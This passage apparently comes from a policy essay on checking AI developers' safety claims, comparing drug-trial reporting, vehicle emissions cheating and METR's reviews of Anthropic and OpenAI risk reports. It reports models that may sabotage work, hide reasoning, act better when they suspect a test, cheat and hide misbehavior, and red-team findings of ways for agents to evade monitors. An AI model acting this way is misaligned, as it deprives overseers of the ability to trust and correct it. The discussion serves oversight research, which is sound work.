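Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average results divided by the standard deviation of the results. The effect size was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, it was 0.37. So about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference came from leaving trials out, and the other 0.04 came from how the articles reported the trials they included.

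In 11 articles, the methods differed from those in the FDA's files. The drug had not done significantly better on the primary outcome, but each article presented a different, positive result as if it had been the main one. Nine of the 11 left out the original primary outcome. AI developers can do something similar by running many benchmarks and announcing the best results, and outsiders usually have no equivalent of the FDA's files to check these claims against.

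The study left out articles that covered several trials, so it probably counted some published trials as unpublished. It also couldn't show whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined the FDA's data, so the effect was real but smaller than the journal articles reported.

### The reanalysis of Study 329

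Reviewers can also use raw data to correct a single article. In Study 329, a trial run in the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) gave 275 adolescents with major depression either the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil), the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. A 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective. The FDA reviewed the trial in 2002, considered it a failure and never approved paroxetine for adolescents.

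*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the trial according to its original protocol. GSK provided access to the patient data and to about 77,000 pages of the forms doctors had filled in on each patient. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo. If the three treatments were equally effective, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, less than the 4-point difference the sponsor had designed the trial to detect.

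The reanalysis also found more harm, counting 11 adolescents on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injuring behavior where the 2001 article had reported five. The sponsor had filed some of these events under the vague label "emotional lability". Counting such events takes judgment, and some of the researchers who did the reanalysis had been expert witnesses in lawsuits over antidepressants, so a neutral team might have reached a somewhat different number. The finding that paroxetine didn't beat placebo is better supported because the FDA reached the same conclusion.

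The FDA had reached that conclusion 13 years earlier, but doctors could still prescribe paroxetine to adolescents, and many relied on the journals. A review protects the regulator's own decision, but it helps others only if they can see it.

### What each check depends on

Registering a test plan in advance works when someone keeps the original and compares it with the report. The FDA did this for antidepressants, while journals published 11 articles that departed from the plans. A 2007 law then required companies to register most drug trials publicly and post their results. A 2022 follow-up by Turner's group on four newer antidepressants found that journals exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs. Public registration probably helped, though four drugs are a small sample. California's AI law, SB 53, doesn't require developers to name their benchmarks before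 running them.

Regulators can use raw data to detect selective analysis. A regulator with all of Hyundai's coastdown runs could have seen that their average was worse than the reported figure. But raw data from Volkswagen's laboratory tests would not have revealed its cheating, because the measurements were genuine.

*Inspection* can find things that are missing from the data. Contag and colleagues discovered how Volkswagen's defeat device worked by reading its code, but some of the documents they used came from car enthusiasts, and they couldn't be completely sure these were authentic. A regulator with a legal right to the code wouldn't have that problem, but would still have to search a large program whose developers may have hidden something in it.

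Penalties have to be large when detection is unlikely. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, for about 590,000 cars. That is about $7,300 per car, on top of the settlements with owners and regulators. Hyundai and Kia's $100 million penalty was about $85 per car. A company that expected only a 10% chance of detection would treat $7,300 as an expected cost of $730. Volkswagen may have given an explanation more because of the threat of losing its 2016 certificates than because of the prospect of a fine.

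*Surprise tests in normal use* catch products that behave differently in the official test. They are less precise than controlled tests because traffic, weather and hills change from one trip to the next. On the long trip to Washington State, the Volkswagen's NOx emissions averaged 0.26 grams per kilometer, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Despite that variation, road tests could easily reveal emissions at 15 times the limit, but it would have been hard to use them to show that a Hyundai used 3% more fuel than its label claimed. Finding an error of that size required a controlled coastdown test.

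## Whether reviewing a developer's tests can replace independent testing

American regulators approve most new drugs by reviewing the trials that companies ran, without repeating them. Regulators could treat AI models the same way, which would probably cost less than testing every model again. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's safety reports since 2025, and its reviews give some idea of what an outsider can find without running the model.

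### What a reviewer can see

In a pure review, the reviewer may redo the developer's calculations and question its staff but doesn't give the model any tasks, because rerunning even one benchmark would count as some testing. All the evidence therefore comes from the developer, and the review's value depends on how much of it the reviewer sees.

| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can check |
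|---|---|
| The published report | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence it gives |
| The method, including prompts, harness, grader and checkpoint | Whether the test could measure what the developer claims |
| Raw data, including every run and every answer | Whether the developer miscounted, or left out unfavorable results |
| Transcripts | Whether the model exploited the test, or the grader made mistakes |
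| Staff | Whether employees' accounts agree with the documents |

Reviewers sometimes get very little of a developer's data. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They could criticize the report's reasoning, but they had no data to check its numbers.

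### The October 2025 review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. This conclusion rested on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

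According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. These included that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and that training had not penalized the model for writing about deception or other bad behavior in its reasoning.

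Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out, so the absence of bad plans in its reasoning becomes weaker evidence of good intentions. An outsider who tested only the finished model would have had little chance of discovering that training might have applied this pressure.

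An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. One of the remaining significant issues was that Opus 4 might recognize a test without reasoning about it in writing, so good behavior in tests was less reassuring than Anthropic thought. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

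Parts of the review depended on trusting Anthropic. METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much effective compute had gone into training one model compared with another. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, and the company invited volunteers through its internal chat system. METR could contact them and other employees privately, but by publication it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. If 5% of employees knew of a serious problem, one randomly chosen interviewee would have a 5% chance of knowing about it. With 15 randomly chosen interviewees, the chance that at least one knew would be 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵), though that person would still have to mention it.

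METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors, the systems that watch for misbehavior, on its own collection of transcripts showing misbehavior. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic researchers, because the behaviors in the collection did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

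### A conclusion the evidence didn't support

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

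METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. People also misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research, although AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

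Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This hardly affects what the survey can show. If all 16 people had answered "no", up to about 17% of similar employees could still have disagreed, and with 15 answers the figure is 18%. But a reader who saw only the total, and not the raw data, probably couldn't have noticed the mistake.

METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what others had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a field. The review showed that Anthropic's argument was weak, but METR needed independent tests and evidence from ordinary use to judge whether the conclusion was right.

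Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR also reviewed the planned changes and still found the support inadequate. In March, METR had also reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on the same model. METR (2026) expected the public version to match the second and promised a new review if any differences affected its opinion. Without a new review, a developer can keep citing a favorable one after changing the document.

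### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, contained a claim that nobody could check by testing a public model. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. The company said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

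Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report with a less definite estimate than the public one. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

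The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader could easily have thought the company was comfortably below two, when its own staff considered it plausible that the company was above two.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

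In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months later, which is a long delay for a warning.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

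METR published a longer assessment the same day. It had worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

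METR chose the question and the method of analysis, but the data came from Anthropic. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so its work was an in-depth review, not an independent test.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) left out the condition about well-specified tasks when it summarized the finding. Such tasks have clear answers, and Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it's unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

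The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

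When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger. The policy threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, so the earlier pace affects whether the company has crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, thinks the public version shows that it has.

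In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The poll result doesn't necessarily conflict with the overall estimate, because research also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Cotra calculates that researchers might need to work about ten times as fast for overall progress to double.

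METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but readers can't see why. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions removed METR's reasons for crediting AI, according to Cotra, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

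METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret it differently if they could see it. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and thinks Congress should ask for the full version.

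### The argument for relying on reviews

Someone who thinks reviews could replace independent tests might argue as follows:

1. Developers get the best performance out of their own models, so outsiders' tests usually give a worse estimate of what a model can do.
2. A reviewer with the raw data will find the errors that matter.
3. Misreporting is rare, or a reviewer would catch it.
4. A fresh test therefore costs time and money and adds little.

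Developers have an advantage in testing their own models. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with OpenAI's changes to the harness, and when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its coding harness. But outsiders sometimes get better results from a model than its developer did. Zeng and colleagues did so with Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

The advantage also depends on the developer's effort. A company has more reason to push for a high score in a launch table than to search for a harness that would put its model over a danger threshold. In the October 2025 review, METR thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks with a very expensive harness, such as one that combines 1,000 attempts by voting. Anthropic's system card had no results from such a harness. A reviewer can notice that a developer didn't try a harness, but someone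 has to run the model with it to find out how well it would have done.

METR's reviews are evidence that reviewers find important errors, at least in evidence the developer already has. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained the model, and METR's reviewers caught the miscounted answer and saw how close the research estimate was to two. But genuine data can be misleading, as Volkswagen's laboratory measurements were.

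METR's work on monitoring shows what reviewers can miss. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's evidence that its monitors were accurate and decided against testing them. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several novel vulnerabilities. Employees from METR and Redwood Research, one from each, later did the same at OpenAI and found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also learned that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began. A careful review of documents could have found that gap, but the testers found the ways around the monitors by trying to evade them.

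These attacks required the same close access as a review, so it would make sense for the same team to do both. But trying to defeat a monitor is a test, so the shared need for access doesn't show that reviews can replace tests.

The evidence that misreporting is rare comes largely from independent tests. Epoch AI had to run eight developers' models to learn that the GPQA Diamond scores the developers reported were close to its own, and outsiders noticed that Meta had used a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. If outsiders stopped testing, they could not tell whether developers were still reporting accurately, and developers would have less to fear from misreporting.

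Reviewers have some protection against deliberate lies. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers to the checklist, so that a false answer would have to get past many people who could recognize it. That would be hard at a large company. METR also asked whether any employees had reported concerns. Anthropic said that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports that it had broken its safety policy on sabotage risks.

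Selective wording is harder to guard against because employees may not consider it wrong. The sentence about a factor of two was consistent with Anthropic's own estimate, so an employee who knew the figures might have seen nothing to report. METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had shared the private one.

In explaining why it gave METR close access, Anthropic said that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to examine this material and report their conclusions. By this reasoning, a review partly replaces publication, but Anthropic doesn't argue that reviews should replace independent tests.

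### What independent tests miss on their own

Independent tests can't replace reviews of a developer's tests either. METR's own tasks gave no usable estimate of Sol's ability, so METR based its judgment of the model on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Better tasks would help, but long ones are hard to make. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model solves half of such tasks on average, its score on a set of five would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so METR can learn little from them about the strongest models. METR staff wrote about this difficulty in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

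Independent experiments can also be biased. In late 2025, METR began a study of whether AI makes programmers faster. Participants chose the tasks, and METR decided which ones they could use AI on. One programmer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, because doing them by hand would be so painful (METR, 2026). If many participants did this, the study would have left out the tasks on which AI helps most and underestimated its effect.

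Anyone who tests only public models cannot learn some facts. Mowshowitz writes that, with the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Scores for unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate look more plausible than a single jump.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse problems. But if a future model showed much less of this behavior, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional test before release can't settle whether it has, because that requires close access to the developer's internal systems.

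### Combining reviews and tests

Each method finds some faults that the others miss.

| Fault in a reported result | Review with raw data | Rerun of the developer's test | New test by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer miscounted or left out runs | Likely to find it | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The score came from a different checkpoint | If the records identify it | Likely, on the public model | Sometimes |
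| The model had seen the questions | Only with access to the training data | No | Yes, with unseen questions |
| The model behaves better when it suspects a test | Perhaps, from transcripts | No | Only if the test looks like real use |
| The reported incident rate in private use is too low | Yes, if the monitor's errors are known | No | No |

In a **review with spot retests**, the reviewer examines the whole report, then reruns a few results chosen at random. Suppose a system card has 40 results and 4 of them are seriously wrong. Rerunning 5 gives a 43% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, and rerunning 10 gives a 70% chance. The developer must not know in advance which results will be rerun. If the developer supplies the model's result on every question, the reviewer can compare the two runs question by question, so each retest can be fairly small.

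A reviewer who uses the developer's settings will repeat any mistake in them, as a laboratory using Hyundai's road load figure would have. To avoid this, the reviewer could change a few conditions that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the prompt, and see whether the score drops.

METR has combined testing with parts of a review. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an assurance checklist while METR was testing GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. But METR ran its own tasks, so this didn't check the scores in OpenAI's launch table.

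When a developer calculates an incident rate from private transcripts, a reviewer can test the monitor that flags incidents instead of testing the model. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic try its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had found. If a reviewer planted 100 known incidents among the monitored transcripts and the monitor flagged only 50, the true rate would be about twice the reported one. This estimate would require the planted incidents to resemble real ones, since a monitor may catch obvious misbehavior and miss subtle cases.

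A developer can register its tests in advance by giving an outsider, before it has any results, a list of the tests it will run, the settings and the rule for deciding what each result means. Drug companies have to do something similar, but METR's reviews of Anthropic didn't involve such a list. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform, and that it say which evidence would change its conclusion if it came out differently. In the same month, METR published a review of the methods OpenAI had used to assess the dangers of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, including METR's recommendations and OpenAI's response.

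Registration would have helped with the factor of two by requiring Anthropic to say beforehand which indicator counted and how it would treat an estimate just under two with a wide margin of error. Registration would also make it harder for a developer to call a danger test inconclusive only after seeing a high score.

A developer could run many tests privately and register only the ones that went well. To prevent this, the outsider should receive the list of registered tests before the final checkpoint exists, and the developer's report should account for every test on it. Because models improve quickly, some registered tests will become too easy, so the developer should be able to add harder ones, as long as it still reports results on the old ones and explains the change.

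An outsider can run the developer's own tests on the public model if the developer hands over its questions, harness and grader. Because this repeats the original test, a clear gap between the two results means that something has gone wrong. This approach would suit safety tests that use private harmful requests, because the developer could share them with one trusted organization without publishing them.

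An outsider with several developers' tests could run all of them on every model under one setup, which would give readers the comparisons missing from the results tables published at launch. OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to this when they tested each other's models in 2025, and the exercise also exposed errors in OpenAI's automatic grading.

An outsider who reruns a developer's tests is still using questions that the developer chose, and a model trained to do well on them would do well again. To check a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, the evaluator therefore needs its own test and access to the model without safeguards. It also needs to review how hard the developer tried to draw out the ability, because a low score from an outsider who had two weeks and an unfamiliar harness is weak evidence too.

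Close reviews take a lot of evaluators' time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. Rerunning a public benchmark takes far less work, and an outsider can do it on the day a model comes out. It therefore makes sense to retest ordinary capability scores and save long reviews for claims about danger and about what happens inside the company.
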